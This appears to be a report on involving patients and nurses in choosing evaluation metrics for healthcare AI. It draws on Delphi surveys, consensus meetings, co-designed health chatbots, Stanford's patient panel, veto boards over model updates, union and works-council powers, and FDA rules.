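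After one round, 24 of 82 outcomes had enough support to go forward. The steering group thought 24 was too many to ask of people who might be close to death, and it had eight weeks left. It decided to have participants re-rate only the outcomes that had passed, aiming to cut the list further. It also brought back two outcomes that had missed the general standard but had the support of every patient and carer on at least one of the survey's two scales.

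The change was sensible, and Bravington and colleagues report it openly. It also returned the decision to the steering group, which included two patient and public partners. *The COMET Handbook*, a guide to developing core outcome sets, advises teams to fix the decision process in the protocol, so that the people in charge can't define consensus afterwards in a way that favours their own beliefs. Teams could also set out in the protocol what they will do if too many items pass.

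A hospital choosing AI metrics could also apply two or three rules to the same votes before settling the list. Items that pass under every rule need little further discussion, so the discussion can focus on items whose inclusion depends on the rule, like the two in the invented example.

### People who leave between rounds

Sinha and colleagues warn that people with minority opinions may be more likely to drop out, which makes the group look more united than it was. In the invented example, nine of the 15 patients didn't consider item 2 critical. If five of those nine dropped out before the next round, patients' support would rise from 40% to 60% without anyone changing their mind.

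Patients don't generally seem to drop out faster than professionals. In the review by Barrington and colleagues, the median response rate in the second round was 84% for patients and 85% for professionals, and in the third it was 91% for both. Individual surveys vary a lot. In one on anal cancer, 26% of patients dropped out between rounds, compared with 15% of professionals, while in the prostate cancer survey professionals dropped out slightly more often.

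Counting all professionals together can hide the loss of nurses. In the bowel obstruction survey, the number of specialist nurses fell from 18 to 8, a larger proportional loss than in any other named profession, while the number of patients and carers fell only from 10 to 8.

It is hard to tell from average scores whether people who dropped out held different opinions. MacLennan and colleagues found that they had given an average score of 6.0, against 5.8 for those who stayed. But an average over 79 outcomes can't show whether someone left because they were alone in caring about one of them. It would be more useful to compare leavers' and stayers' scores on each outcome, especially where the groups disagreed.

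Shorter surveys probably improve completion. The bowel obstruction survey asked people to rate 82 outcomes on two scales each, and 55% of those who said they had experience of the condition did not finish the first round. How a team recruits patients may also affect response. Barrington and colleagues report a median second-round response of 89% where teams recruited through treatment centres and 77% where they used patient organisations, although the higher figure comes from only six surveys.

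A panel can have low dropout and still be unrepresentative, for example if all its patients are graduates. Of the 78 core outcome sets in the review, only eight reported anything about participants' education or social and economic status.

### Agreement and deference

When patients and professionals end up with similar scores, the scores alone cannot show whether the groups persuaded each other or one gave way. Sinha and colleagues call the latter conformity, and note that participants may tailor their answers to a group they consider more authoritative.

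One way to find out is to ask people why they changed. Fish, MacLennan and colleagues (2020), in *"Vicarious thinking" was a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys*, collected 2,298 reasons from three cancer surveys. The most common was having had time to reflect. The next was trying to see an outcome from someone else's point of view, often after looking at other people's scores. Professionals gave this second reason about three times as often as patients did:

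| Survey | Professionals' reasons | Patients' reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Anal cancer | 48% | 13% |
| Stomach cancer | 18% | 6% |
| Prostate cancer | 67% | 21% |

When participants said whose scores had influenced them, they named patients in 103 cases, professionals in 16 and both in 27. Patients often cited their own experience instead, which professionals never did. If these accounts are accurate, professionals learned from patients more than patients deferred to professionals.

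The reasons people gave may not be accurate, because people choose what to admit. It is easier for a doctor to write "I listened to patients" than "I copied my colleagues", and a patient may not notice that they deferred to others. In the stomach cancer survey, fewer than a third of the people asked gave any reason.

Brookes and colleagues describe an experiment in which Meijering and colleagues randomly assigned participants to see either other people's reasons alone or the reasons together with summary scores. Participants who saw only the reasons ended up agreeing less. This is consistent with the idea that seeing summary scores moves people towards agreement in a way that reasons alone do not, although the scores also contain real information about what others think.

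Seeing other people's scores unsettles some participants. *Participating in core outcome set development via Delphi surveys* (Biggane, Williamson and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with 24 patients and professionals who had taken part in a Delphi survey. A young health professional described "moments of almost insecurity" on seeing how experts had answered. A patient aged over 75 worried about having contributed nothing, because "I really wasn't sure what I was doing". People this unsure have little reason to keep a score that few others share.

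While reviewing the scores, another patient imagined having a treatment she hadn't had and realised she wouldn't want it. She changed some answers for that reason, not to please anyone. A survey that discouraged people from changing their answers would lose this kind of reflection.

Deferring to others can also be reasonable. A patient who rated a model's C-statistic as critical because it sounds scientific has good reason to reconsider after seeing that statisticians rate it low, but much less reason to lower their rating of being woken at night. In most of these surveys, though, people saw only the ratings and not the reasons for them.

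None of the feedback trials included people who rated twice without seeing anyone's scores, so they can't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of time. A trial on AI metrics could compare four versions of the second round:

- no scores
- scores without saying whose they are
- scores labelled as doctors', nurses' or patients'
- labelled scores with a short reason from each group

If patients lowered their rating of night-time disturbance only when the low scores were labelled "doctors", that would be good evidence of deference. Persuasion would be the better explanation if they lowered it only after reading a reason for the low scores.

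Few hospitals have enough nurses and patients to run such a trial on their own, but organisers can take easier precautions. Biggane and colleagues advise asking participants to consider others' scores while making clear that they don't have to change their own. Organisers can also publish each group's first-round scores next to the final ones, and guarantee a discussion of anything that nearly all the nurses or nearly all the patients rated critical before seeing the doctors' scores.

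## Reports from joint workshops and consensus meetings

In the meeting that usually follows a Delphi survey, participants can explain their reasons and reword each other's proposals, but they lose much of their anonymity. Through such meetings, patients have changed what researchers measure. There is far less evidence on which formats help less powerful participants, because most advice comes from organisers' experience and hardly anyone has compared formats.

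### How fatigue entered arthritis research

The best-known case, which did not involve AI, is OMERACT (Outcome Measures in Rheumatology), an international group that works out what trials in arthritis and related diseases should measure. It held its first conference in 1992, after two of its leaders noticed that European and North American trials of rheumatoid arthritis used different endpoints, which made the results very hard to combine. According to *The COMET Handbook*, OMERACT at first developed its core outcome sets without involving patients.

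OMERACT's sixth conference, in 2002, included a workshop on outcomes from the patient's perspective. Fatigue emerged as a major outcome in rheumatoid arthritis, and participants agreed to consider it for the core set. Young and Bagley (2016), in *Including patients in core outcome set development*, cite fatigue as an outcome that researchers and clinicians had overlooked until patients identified it. Rheumatologists had presumably heard patients complain of tiredness for decades, but the complaint had more influence once patients helped choose the measures. Interviews or a survey might have had the same effect, so OMERACT's history is better evidence for asking patients than for holding meetings.

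### Swapping roles in a Chinese chatbot project

P&P Care is a chatbot that gives health advice in parts of China with few doctors. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, *Nature Health*, 2026) reports that patients, carers and community health workers, including village doctors, helped to develop it. *Building a primary care chatbot with people, not for them*, the researchers' own account, describes workshops in which researchers and community members swapped roles. Engineers played elderly patients who struggled to explain their symptoms, while community members played designers and criticised prototypes.

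The first workshops, in Beijing, brought together 12 patients, eight carers, 16 health workers and eight researchers. The organisers asked community members what they would value most if they could design a health chatbot. Two of the six qualities that the team later used to score conversations came from their answers:

- attention, meaning that the consultation lasts about as long as the person expects
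- conciseness, meaning that the exchange is clear and brief

The other four were the person's awareness of their own health needs, recognition of what the person wants, completeness and empathy. Doctors' rubrics can reward long, exhaustive answers, as critics say of HealthBench, so measuring conciseness helps balance completeness.

The community had less influence over the scoring. A panel of five experts and two laypeople marked the conversations, and in the final trial a single assessor marked each one. Assessors had to judge from the dialogue whether its length had suited the participant, although the team could have asked the participant directly. The choice of judge also mattered for awareness of health needs, another of the six qualities. The trial compared people who had short training videos before using the chatbot with people who did not. Assessors gave the trained group higher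 marks for awareness (2.95 out of 5, against 2.34), but the two groups rated their own awareness almost the same (3.79 and 3.72). Li and colleagues interpret this as a gap between what people know and what they think they know. It could also mean that assessors and participants had different ideas of what awareness is.

All 2,113 people in the trial used the co-designed chatbot, so the results can't show whether co-design improved it. Li and colleagues also say that swapping roles reduces tokenism and imbalances of power, but they did not compare it with ordinary workshops. The idea is plausible, because a village doctor told to act as the designer has permission to criticise. But an engineer's portrayal of an elderly patient could replace the views of real ones, as a simulated patient might.

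Workshop location also matters. Only a later pilot in rural areas showed that just four of ten consultations in mountainous regions were completed, because the internet connection was too poor.

### A warning about old conversations

Some of the same researchers developed PreA, a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a hospital specialist. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* that 120 patients and carers, 36 community health workers, 38 nurses and 15 doctors tested early versions. The co-design process produced five qualities for judging PreA's conversations: efficiency, recognising the patient's needs, clarity, comprehensiveness and friendliness. Four doctors and a graduate student with training in AI ethics then scored the conversations on these qualities, with no patients or nurses on the panel, even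 for friendliness.

The team had planned to train the model on recordings of local consultations. *Why building AI for healthcare requires stakeholders, not just a dataset* reports that a community health worker objected at a workshop that if they did, "you will just teach it our old problems." The team later tested this by giving one copy of PreA extra training on 515 local consultations. Experts scored the retrained copy's diagnoses at 2.47 out of 5, compared with 4.67 for the version without the extra training. The retrained copy also failed to offer a needed diagnosis in 30% of cases.

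The experiment supports the health worker's warning. Tao and colleagues go further and conclude that co-design is a better strategy than collecting local data, but both versions started from the same co-designed model, so the experiment didn't test a chatbot without co-design. The warning also applies to labels, because if the team had rated each version by how closely it resembled local doctors, the worse one might well have scored higher.

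### Patients who helped choose a pass mark's measure

MARVIN is a chatbot from Montreal for people living with HIV. Jaiswal, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Perspective on patient and non-academic partner engagement*, describe a design committee of patients, healthcare providers and researchers, whose patient members could vote on changes to how the chatbot worked for users. Patients also helped choose the questionnaires for testing it, including measures of usability and acceptability. MARVIN had to reach a set score on such measures before it could move to the next stage of development. The paper is the team's reflection on its own work, and it doesn't report which questionnaires the researchers would have chosen alone.

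STANDING Together, an international project on bias in health datasets, involved patients and members of the public alongside researchers, clinicians and regulators. In total, 194 people took part in its Delphi process, which ended with a meeting. In 2024 the project published 29 recommendations on how to describe a dataset's gaps and check whether an AI system works for different groups. This is good evidence that patients can take part in technical work on AI, although the totals don't show which recommendations would have been different without them.

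### Three consensus meetings compared

Reports on core outcome sets for clinical trials give more detail about the meetings themselves. Three are especially useful here, although none involved AI:

- Sherratt, Allin and colleagues (2020), in *Core outcome set for uncomplicated acute appendicitis in children and young people*
- Hall, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The COMiT'ID Study*, on tinnitus, a persistent ringing or other noise that has no outside source
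- Marson, Manning and colleagues (2021), in *Development of the CORE-Kids core set of outcome domains*, on broken arms and legs in children

| | Appendicitis | Tinnitus | Childhood fractures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Surgeons and families met separately | Three joint meetings, one for each type of treatment | One joint meeting |
| Voters | 17 surgeons; 9 parents and 2 patients | 16 to 19 at each meeting, with a planned 50:50 split between patients and professionals | 13 surgeons, 9 parents or young people, 4 therapists, 2 nurses, 2 researchers |
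| Votes needed to keep an outcome | 70% at either meeting | 70% of everyone present | More than 70% of everyone present |
| Outcomes kept | 14 | 5, 5 and 2 | 8 for all fractures, plus 1 each for arms and legs |

Before these meetings, the appendicitis and fracture teams had interviewed families to find outcomes that earlier trials had missed. The appendicitis interviews produced eight outcomes, all already in the published literature. The fracture interviews produced 45 that were missing from a review of 100 trials, such as climbing, putting on shoes and seeing friends. Interviews can therefore add many outcomes or very few to the initial list, and a team can't predict which before doing them.

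### Separate or joint meetings

Organisers disagree about whether patients and professionals should meet together. Young and Bagley describe three workshops on involving patients in core outcome sets, for which 115 people from 11 countries registered. Some participants feared that more powerful people would dominate the patients in a joint meeting. Others objected to this assumption and thought patients could make their case with good support and a skilled facilitator. The workshops collected opinions from people who had chosen to discuss the subject, so they can't show which side is right.

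Separate meetings can prevent one group from talking another out of an outcome it values, as the appendicitis project shows. Sherratt and colleagues had planned a joint meeting, but too few people could come, so they held one for surgeons and another for families. Both groups kept ten outcomes. The families also kept wound complications and the child's stress or distress, while the surgeons kept length of hospital stay and time away from full activity. All four went into the final set because support at either meeting was enough.

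The surgeons voted to leave distress out without hearing from the parents who wanted it in. The arrangement also protected the preferences of the surgeons, who were the stronger group. Their vote alone put time away from full activity in the set, although the families had left it out and only 17% of people in the last survey round had rated it as critical.

Patients and parents can also change their minds without pressure from professionals. In the survey, they had supported measuring pain scores and fever after treatment. At their own meeting, with no surgeons voting, they decided that neither was critical and dropped both. If this had happened in a joint meeting, an observer might easily have attributed the change to pressure from the surgeons.

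Discussion at a joint meeting changed the final set in the tinnitus project. "Helplessness" had passed the survey, but participants disliked its negative tone and preferred "sense of control", which had failed because only 65% of clinical researchers rated it critical. After discussion, 95% of participants agreed to replace "helplessness" with "sense of control" in the final set. If the groups had met separately, they could have chosen different wordings and left the organisers to decide between them.

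To choose AI metrics, a hospital could first have nurses and patients meet separately, so that each group can decide what it most wants to keep and choose someone to present it. Both groups would then meet the doctors and data scientists. This takes longer than a single meeting, and people who arrive with an agreed position may be harder to persuade. But it gives the weaker groups some protection, and they still have a chance to change a doctor's mind.

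### Facilitators and small groups

A facilitator decides who speaks next and when to move on. A facilitator with no vote and no stake in the outcome has less reason to cut short an inconvenient argument. The tinnitus meetings had an impartial facilitator and two "table hosts" who encouraged everyone to contribute to the small-group discussions. A researcher who did not vote facilitated the fracture meeting.

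Participants in Young and Bagley's workshops tended to prefer a leader who was an expert in running meetings to one who was an expert in the disease. A few suggested that a patient and a researcher could lead together. But a leader from outside the field may not notice when someone makes a false technical claim. A meeting about AI metrics would therefore need a statistician to answer questions, preferably one who hadn't built the system and had no vote.

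The fracture team also tried to keep individuals from dominating by having participants write down their own choices before discussing them in four groups of six to eight people. All the participants then sorted the resulting 58 proposals into 15 clusters and named each cluster. Grouping proposals keeps the list manageable, but a specific concern can be lost under a broad heading. If a group merged "woken at night by needless checks" into "patient experience", a hospital could later measure patient experience without asking about sleep.

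A neutral facilitator cannot control what the organisers decide beforehand. After seeing the tinnitus survey results, the project's management team decided to limit each final set to six outcomes. It asked each meeting to approve the limit, and between 79% and 94% agreed. A hospital that wanted only three metrics for an alert system should also ask its meeting participants to approve the limit, because a short list makes it easier to leave out a small group's concerns.

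None of the three papers reports how long each person spoke or whose proposals others took up, so readers can't tell whether these precautions worked. An observer could record both in future meetings. It would be especially useful to note when a nurse or patient makes a suggestion that the group ignores until a doctor repeats it.

### Anonymous votes and equal numbers

All three projects used anonymous electronic voting at their meetings, which, as in a survey, can't make up for unequal numbers. In the fracture meeting, three outcomes fell short even though they had enough support among families, and among all the participants who weren't doctors:

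- the child's sleep
- the cost to the family
- how far the injured limb could move

Range of movement is a surprise here, because it is a traditional clinical measure that trials of childhood fractures often report. Families sometimes want a technical measure that surgeons would drop, so organisers shouldn't assume that patients care only about feelings and daily life.

Marson and colleagues found these differences by recounting the votes without the doctors, and then with only the families. Any meeting can do this if its voting system records each person's group but not their name. In the fracture meeting, participants each divided seven points among the proposed outcomes and saw the totals before the final vote. A team worried about deference should hold a first anonymous vote before showing any totals.

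Equal numbers make it easier for patients to block an outcome. With 19 voters and a 70% threshold, an outcome needs 14 votes, so any six people can block it. If nine of the 19 are patients, they can do this even when three of them disagree, but they still need at least five professionals on their side to add an outcome. In the fracture meeting, an outcome needed 22 of the 30 votes, so the nine parents and young people could block one on their own only if they all voted against it. The 13 surgeons could block one even if four of them disagreed.

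The main difficulty with equal numbers is recruiting enough patients. The appendicitis team invited 818 parents and patients to its survey, but only 11 came to the final meeting, and two of those were parents who had come with their partners. Families explained that they had recovered and moved on. People who have spent a few days on a ward with an alert system may feel the same, so a hospital might do better to recruit patients with long-term illnesses who are admitted often, though their experience is not typical. It could also invite fewer doctors, which requires no extra recruitment but may cause some resentment.

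### Preparation, plain language and support

Patients and nurses can't argue about a measure they don't understand. The appendicitis team sent everyone a booklet with the survey results before the meeting. The lessons MARVIN's organisers list include providing introductory materials before each session, having documents in two languages and mixing online and in-person meetings. In the tinnitus project, every outcome had a plain-language definition, and the team rewrote seven definitions after participants commented.

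Young and Bagley report that workshop participants wanted training for patients who help to run a project, but some worried that formal training for patients who are there to give their own opinions could influence those opinions. One way to reduce this risk is to explain what a measure means without explaining why experts like it.

The wording of questions also matters. Workshop participants suggested asking patients what changes in their life would show them that a treatment was helping. For an alert system, the equivalent might be "What would make you think that this system had let you down?" This is easier to answer than a request to propose evaluation criteria, but someone then has to turn the answer into a metric. The patient should check that metric, because a data scientist can lose some of the answer's meaning when translating it.

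Support during the meeting can help people who would otherwise stay silent. Each tinnitus meeting had two "patient buddies" to support the patients. At the appendicitis families' meeting, two families from the project's advisory group and a specialist in patient involvement helped the discussion along but did not vote. A supporter can notice that someone looks lost and ask the facilitator to go back a step.

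Participants in Young and Bagley's workshops warned that carers can also easily drown out patients, particularly children and people with cognitive impairments. The appendicitis families' meeting protected families from surgeons' influence, but it had nine parents and only two patients, so the parents may have drowned out the children. Anyone attending to support a patient should help them express their opinion without offering one, and should not have a vote.

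### Payment and time

In their review of digital health, Baines and colleagues found that time and money were among the most common barriers to patient involvement. Payment allows people who would otherwise lose wages to attend, and it signals that their time is worth as much as that of the salaried professionals. Jaiswal and colleagues recommend paying fairly and being open about the amount from the start, because people's expectations differ.

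Payment is expensive and may make people reluctant to criticise the organisation that pays them. A hospital can reduce this reluctance by paying people for attending, whatever they say, and by having someone outside the AI project handle the payments. Payment also can't remove every obstacle to taking part. MARVIN's early testers included too few women, and Jaiswal and colleagues suspect that one reason was the need to use Facebook Messenger.

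Nurses may already be on salary, but they can't leave a ward to attend a workshop unless somebody covers their patients. A meeting at two in the afternoon suits managers and data scientists but excludes nurses on night shifts, who have the most experience of night-time alerts.

### Nurses as a separate group

The appendicitis project included no nurses, and Sherratt and colleagues accept that a broader range of health professionals might have strengthened it. The fracture meeting included only two nurses, so a recount of their votes would show little about what nurses in general want.

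Giving nurses their own group would let them compare experiences before they meet the doctors, and would make it obvious if the final list contained nothing they had asked for. There are few documented examples in AI. In *Using human-centered design to shape locally relevant AI in health care*, the global health organisation PATH describes one in Kenya, where it ran workshops for primary care nurses. The nurses recorded clinical scenarios in their own words and explained what they needed to know to make decisions. PATH is using the work to build a dataset and a guide that includes evaluation criteria. The nurses were the main participants, so the project doesn't show how they would have fared in a meeting with doctors.

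A separate group also has drawbacks. A small hospital may struggle to release enough nurses, and a charge nurse may dominate bedside nurses just as a consultant would. The organisers could invite only bedside nurses to the first session, or collect anonymous written suggestions before anyone speaks.

### Written reasons for rejected proposals

When a meeting drops a proposal, the person who made it should be able to find out why. The tinnitus team published reasons for the outcomes each meeting set aside, including 17 for sound-based treatments and 19 for psychological ones. MARVIN's team recommends a log of decisions. Having to publish a reason makes it harder for organisers to drop an awkward measure without discussing it. The record takes time to write, though, and the note-taker may tidy up an argument or leave out the one that settled the matter.

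Hall and colleagues also emailed the final sets to everyone from the surveys for a last vote. Fewer than half replied, and about 98% of those who did were in favour. The team then asked the four people who had voted against for their reasons. One wanted trials to measure and report the harms of treatment. Harms had not won enough votes to enter any of the sets, but the published recommendations stress the importance of reporting them.

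Written reasons are particularly useful for AI because the facts behind them can change. Participants might reject "minutes of nursing time per alert" because the hospital cannot record it. If the hospital later buys a system that logs when staff respond, the nurses can cite the written reason and ask for the measure again.

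## Who holds the final decision in hospitals, contracts and law

A hospital can run a fair meeting, publish its reasons for every rejected proposal and then ignore the result. What patients and nurses can do about that depends on the powers they hold after the meeting:

- to advise, which means giving an opinion that someone else is free to ignore
- to vote, which means sharing in the decision but possibly losing
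- to block, which means stopping a decision without anyone else's support
- to demand an answer, which means making the people in charge explain a refusal

Suppose nurses want a hospital to judge an alert system partly by the minutes of work it adds to each shift. As advisers, they can only suggest the measure. If they have two votes on a committee of eleven, they need four other members to vote with them. If they can block the launch, they can delay it until the hospital agrees to collect the figure. If they can demand an answer, managers may still refuse the measure but must give their reason in writing.

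### Stanford's patient panel, step by step

In *Engaging Patients in AI Governance*, Mello, Nag and colleagues (2026) write that US healthcare organisations largely exclude patients from AI governance, which clinicians, data scientists and ethicists dominate. They describe Stanford Health Care, a Californian hospital system, as an exception. Two of the four authors run its patient programme and the other two are patients in it, so they know the programme well but aren't neutral about it.

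Stanford reviews proposed AI tools through a process called a FURM assessment (Fair, Useful and Reliable Models). According to Stanford HAI's *Making AI Work for Health Care* (2024), it covers what problem the tool would solve, whether staff could realistically use it, and how the hospital will check the benefits after launch. Low-stakes tools, such as one that transcribes video meetings, don't need a review. The Healthcare Ethical Assessment Lab for AI (HEAL-AI) handles the ethical part and runs the Patient Partner Panel. HEAL-AI's *Our Process* and HEAL-AI's *Patient Partner Panel* describe these steps:

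1. The lab recruits volunteers from the hospital's existing programme for patients and families, trains them in person in the basics of AI, and pays them for their time.
2. When a team proposes a tool, the lab asks how it works and where it would fit into care.
3. The lab interviews 8 to 10 people, drawn from the tool's proposers, the clinicians who would use it, and patients.
4. Panel members who will discuss the tool receive a plain-English explainer. It covers what the tool does, why its proposers want it, what they know about its performance, and how it might affect patients and staff.
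5. Four members discuss the tool on a video call with a moderator, thinking aloud about possible problems and how they would want the hospital to resolve them.
6. The lab analyses the transcripts and drafts a report with recommendations. The whole panel can suggest revisions, and a group of AI ethics experts checks the draft.
7. The final report goes to the tool's proposers and to the hospital's Data Science Executive Committee, which decides whether to go ahead.

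The lab designed all this to take no more than 30 days for each tool.

HEAL-AI describes a panel of 10 volunteers who joined in autumn 2024, while Stanford Law School's *The Importance of Engaging Patients in Health Care AI Governance* says the team recruited 14. Both could be right if four people left or joined later, but neither account explains the difference. The Law School also describes monthly focus groups, while the lab says members take part every couple of months. These schedules are compatible if four of the ten members attend each session, because each person would then attend about every ten weeks.

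A group of four can easily miss a problem. If one patient in five would notice it, four patients picked at random have a 59% chance of including someone who would, and ten have an 89% chance. This is a good reason to let the whole panel review the draft, though people may notice less when reading a finished report than when discussing the tool.

Panel members are not a random sample either. STAT News' *How Stanford patients help expose ‘fault lines’ in health AI adoption* describes one of them, Eric Gries, as "handpicked" by Stanford. Gries cared for his wife while she had a mechanical heart pump and then a transplant, and later for his brother-in-law after a heart transplant. Mello points out that people with that much hospital experience are well placed to see where a tool would disrupt care.

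The lab also asks its patient panel how a predictive tool should balance the risk of false positives against the risk of false negatives. Net benefit depends on this weighting. Ten experienced volunteers can't set it for everyone, but they could tell the hospital if its doctors had assumed a weighting far from anything the volunteers would accept.

### What the panel has changed, and who decides

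According to Stanford FSI's *STAT Features Stanford’s Ethical Assessment Lab for AI in Health Care*, STAT reported that patients were reshaping decisions about issues including alert fatigue, missed diagnoses and overnight blood draws. Sensitivity and the share of correct alerts don't measure burdens such as overnight blood draws. But a list of topics is weak evidence that patients influenced decisions. Stronger evidence would show a tool's threshold or monitoring plan before and after the panel discussed it.

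The lab has begun to publish sample assessments. HEAL-AI's *Resources* lists reports on three tools: one that helps radiologists write reports, one that summarises clinic visits, and one that predicts whether an appeal against an insurance refusal will succeed and drafts the appeal letter. None of these tools predicts which patients will become ill, so the reports are unlikely to show how patients would set an alert threshold.

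*Development of a Method for Identifying Ethical Considerations*, an undated slide presentation by Char, one of the lab's directors, lists whether the recommendations lead to action as a question for future work. The slides also describe interviews about a model that predicts death so that doctors can discuss future care with seriously ill patients. One interviewee recalled a request to find patients with 24 hours or less to live, so that the hospital could keep them under observation without formally admitting them. If they died there, their deaths wouldn't count. The recorded death rate would have improved without anyone living longer, and an evaluation that used deaths among admitted patients as its main outcome would have counted this as a success.

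Interviews can also cast doubt on a whole project. Char reports that interviews revealed no clear use at Stanford for AI that helps manage blood clots in the lung, partly because the hospital had no dedicated team to treat them. HEAL-AI says it sometimes helps the hospital turn down a tool.

The panel can't reject a tool, though. Becker's Hospital Review's *Stanford wields a 'FURM' test on AI* reports that a governance group that includes members of the executive team makes the final decision. The patients' advice reaches that group through a report written by ethicists. The lab also coaches proposers to make the strongest possible case for responsible use of their tool. This probably makes them more willing to accept changes, but it can conflict with the lab's job of telling executives when a tool isn't worth using.

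Stanford could strengthen the panel with little effort by requiring the committee to reply in writing to each recommendation. Patients could then demand an answer, and the replies would provide data on the question Char left open.

Copying the arrangement could be harder. Stanford Health Policy's *Stanford Team Wins PCORI Funding Award* reports that the team received $1 million from a US research funder to develop its methods, which include the patient panel and FairFlow, a computer tool for measuring bias. FairFlow simulates what happens to different groups after a model makes a recommendation, such as patients who can't easily come in for the recommended extra care. A smaller hospital could still use the cheapest parts, such as the explainer and the four-person discussion.

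The AI Centre for Value Based Healthcare, a British consortium, has patients on its Data Allocation Committee alongside clinicians, scientists and data protection experts. The committee has reviewed healthcare AI proposals for four years, according to a guest article for Understanding Patient Data by three of its members, two NHS patients and an ethics specialist. Patients in the room can answer an argument as soon as someone makes it, which Stanford's panel can't do. How much power they have depends on the committee's rules.

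### A veto over model updates

The community boards that Bielick and colleagues propose would go further than any of these arrangements, because they could veto updates to a model. Each board would use a dashboard of fairness measures that the community helped define.

Updates matter because a hospital can approve one model and end up with another. Bielick and colleagues cite a study that tracked four models over two and a half years and 1.83 million records. Performance declined gradually, most noticeably at one year, as the patients changed. Developers therefore need to retrain models, and retraining can help some patients while harming others. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 patients deteriorate, and ten of those 60 speak limited English:

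| Patients who deteriorate | Caught by the old model | Caught by the update |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent in English | 30 of 50 (60%) | 36 of 50 (72%) |
| Limited English | 6 of 10 (60%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| All | 36 of 60 (60%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

A committee that looked only at the last row would approve the update. A board with a veto could block it until the developer dealt with the drop among people with limited English. A developer who expected this might check that group before proposing the update, so the veto could have an effect even if no one used it. An adviser could raise the same concern, but the committee could reply that the average had improved.

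Blocking the update would also do harm, because the old model misses six fluent English speakers whom the new one would catch. The old model may also get worse while the argument continues. Some updates fix dangerous faults, and a board that meets every two months could delay them. The dashboard also needs enough data, since a fall from six to four out of ten could easily be chance.

Another objection is that the board's members may not represent patients as a whole. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation*, which examines Singapore's guidelines, warns that recruiting whoever is easiest to reach in advocacy groups can over-represent patients who understand health information, are comfortable with technology and already use the health system. Jaiswal and colleagues add that patients often lack the resources to take part meaningfully, even when researchers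 invite them. Poor representation matters more if the board has a veto, because the hospital cannot ignore a veto as it could ignore advice. If the hospital chooses the members, it may also pick people who are unlikely to object.

Many boards would also have little evidence to review. Bielick and colleagues cite a study of 2,425 US hospitals that use predictive models. It found that 61% checked accuracy on their own patients and 44% checked for bias. Better-resourced hospitals did these checks more often. Bielick and colleagues accept that local evaluation is expensive, and want vendors to supply the tools for it and governments to fund shared facilities. They also question whether hospitals that can't evaluate AI safely should use it at all. But a hospital without an AI system may miss patients the system would have caught.

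A veto that only delays an update would avoid some of these problems. The board could hold up an update for 30 days, after which the hospital could proceed if it published its reasons. Urgent safety repairs could go ahead immediately, and the board would review them afterwards. The board and the hospital could also agree beforehand how large a drop in any group's results would justify a delay. This seems a better first step than an absolute veto, since the hospital would keep responsibility for its patients but would have to explain publicly why it overrode the board.

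Either kind of veto also depends on the purchase contract. When a company supplies the model, the hospital can refuse an update only if the contract lets it keep the old version or switch the system off. Otherwise, even a board with a formal veto could find that the company had already installed the update. The hospital also needs a right to see results by patient group.

### What nurses can enforce

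Nurses need a say in choosing the metrics and the freedom to disagree with an individual alert. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a nurse, Hart, who was helping in an emergency department when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's AI had flagged possible sepsis, so the charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart noticed a dialysis catheter, a sign that the patient's kidneys were failing, and warned that so much fluid might flood her lungs. The charge nurse pointed to the alert and repeated the instruction.

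A hospital that measures how often staff follow the protocol would count obedience here as a success and refusal as a failure. If nurses have the right to override, the hospital therefore also needs to measure whether their overrides are correct. It could record each override with the nurse's reason, then have clinicians review a sample of the cases without knowing what the nurse decided. If nurses are usually right to override a certain kind of alert, the problem is in the alert or the protocol.

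Seats on committees could help nurses obtain such a metric. Hagland quotes nursing leader Brad Goettl, who worries that nurses are not governing the clinical tools that hospitals give them. A 2021 New York law gives nurses some influence through committee seats, although it covers staffing levels and not AI. Nurses and other front-line staff must make up at least half of each hospital's staffing committee. If the committee can't agree on a plan, the chief executive decides, but must publish both sides' final proposals and their reasons. Nurses on such a committee could argue that an alert system adds work and ask for figures on it.

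Union contracts can make an employer's promise enforceable, usually through an independent arbitrator. Under US federal labour law, private employers must bargain with a recognised union over working conditions and provide information that is relevant to the bargaining. A union could therefore ask how many alerts each nurse receives, though an employer might dispute how much of the data it has to share. To affect evaluation, a contract would need specific terms, such as:

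- a trial period in which the hospital measures nurses' extra work before it decides whether to keep a tool
- regular access for nurses to records of alerts, overrides and errors
- protection from discipline for nurses who override an alert in good faith and record why

A contract could also settle who is responsible when a tool makes an error. Wells and Park report that nurses often get no guidance on this. But the law's protection excludes supervisors, and in 2006 the US labour board ruled that permanent charge nurses at a Michigan hospital were supervisors. A contract that protects bedside nurses who question an alert might therefore not cover the charge nurses who pass it on.

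German law requires most private employers with a works council (a body that employees elect) to get the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If they can't agree, a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair decides. An alert system that records how quickly each nurse responds would probably fall under this rule. The council could refuse the response log, or accept it only if the hospital used the data to measure workload and not to discipline individuals. The council would have no similar power over the model's sensitivity. Public and church-run hospitals have separate rules.

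### Regulators and performance criteria

A regulator can influence a metric long before most hospitals see the system or can comment on it. MedCity News (2026) reports that Bayesian, a US company, spent years working with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before the agency cleared its sepsis tool. According to its founder, Suchi Saria, this work included defining sepsis reliably, assessing the risks of missed cases and alert fatigue, and planning how to monitor the tool in use. Many other AI sepsis tools have had no FDA review because companies offered them as general decision support software. For those tools, the hospital's own evaluation matters even more.

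The FDA can consider patients' priorities in its decisions. Its 2016 guidance on patient preference information describes studies, including choice experiments, of which benefits and risks patients find acceptable. A company could use such a study to show how many needless biopsies people would accept to find one more cancer. Submitting one is voluntary, and because the guidance is about patients' preferences, it gives companies no reason to ask nurses about their workload. The guidance also focuses on applications for high-risk or novel devices. Most AI devices instead enter the US market after the company shows that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device, which tends to carry old performance measures over to new products.

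Since 2022, US law has allowed a company to get a plan for future product updates approved in advance, then make the planned changes without a new application. For AI products, the FDA expects the plan to state how the company will test each change and what results the change must achieve. Patients and nurses who want to influence those required results would need to be involved when the company writes the plan, which may be years before their hospital buys the product.

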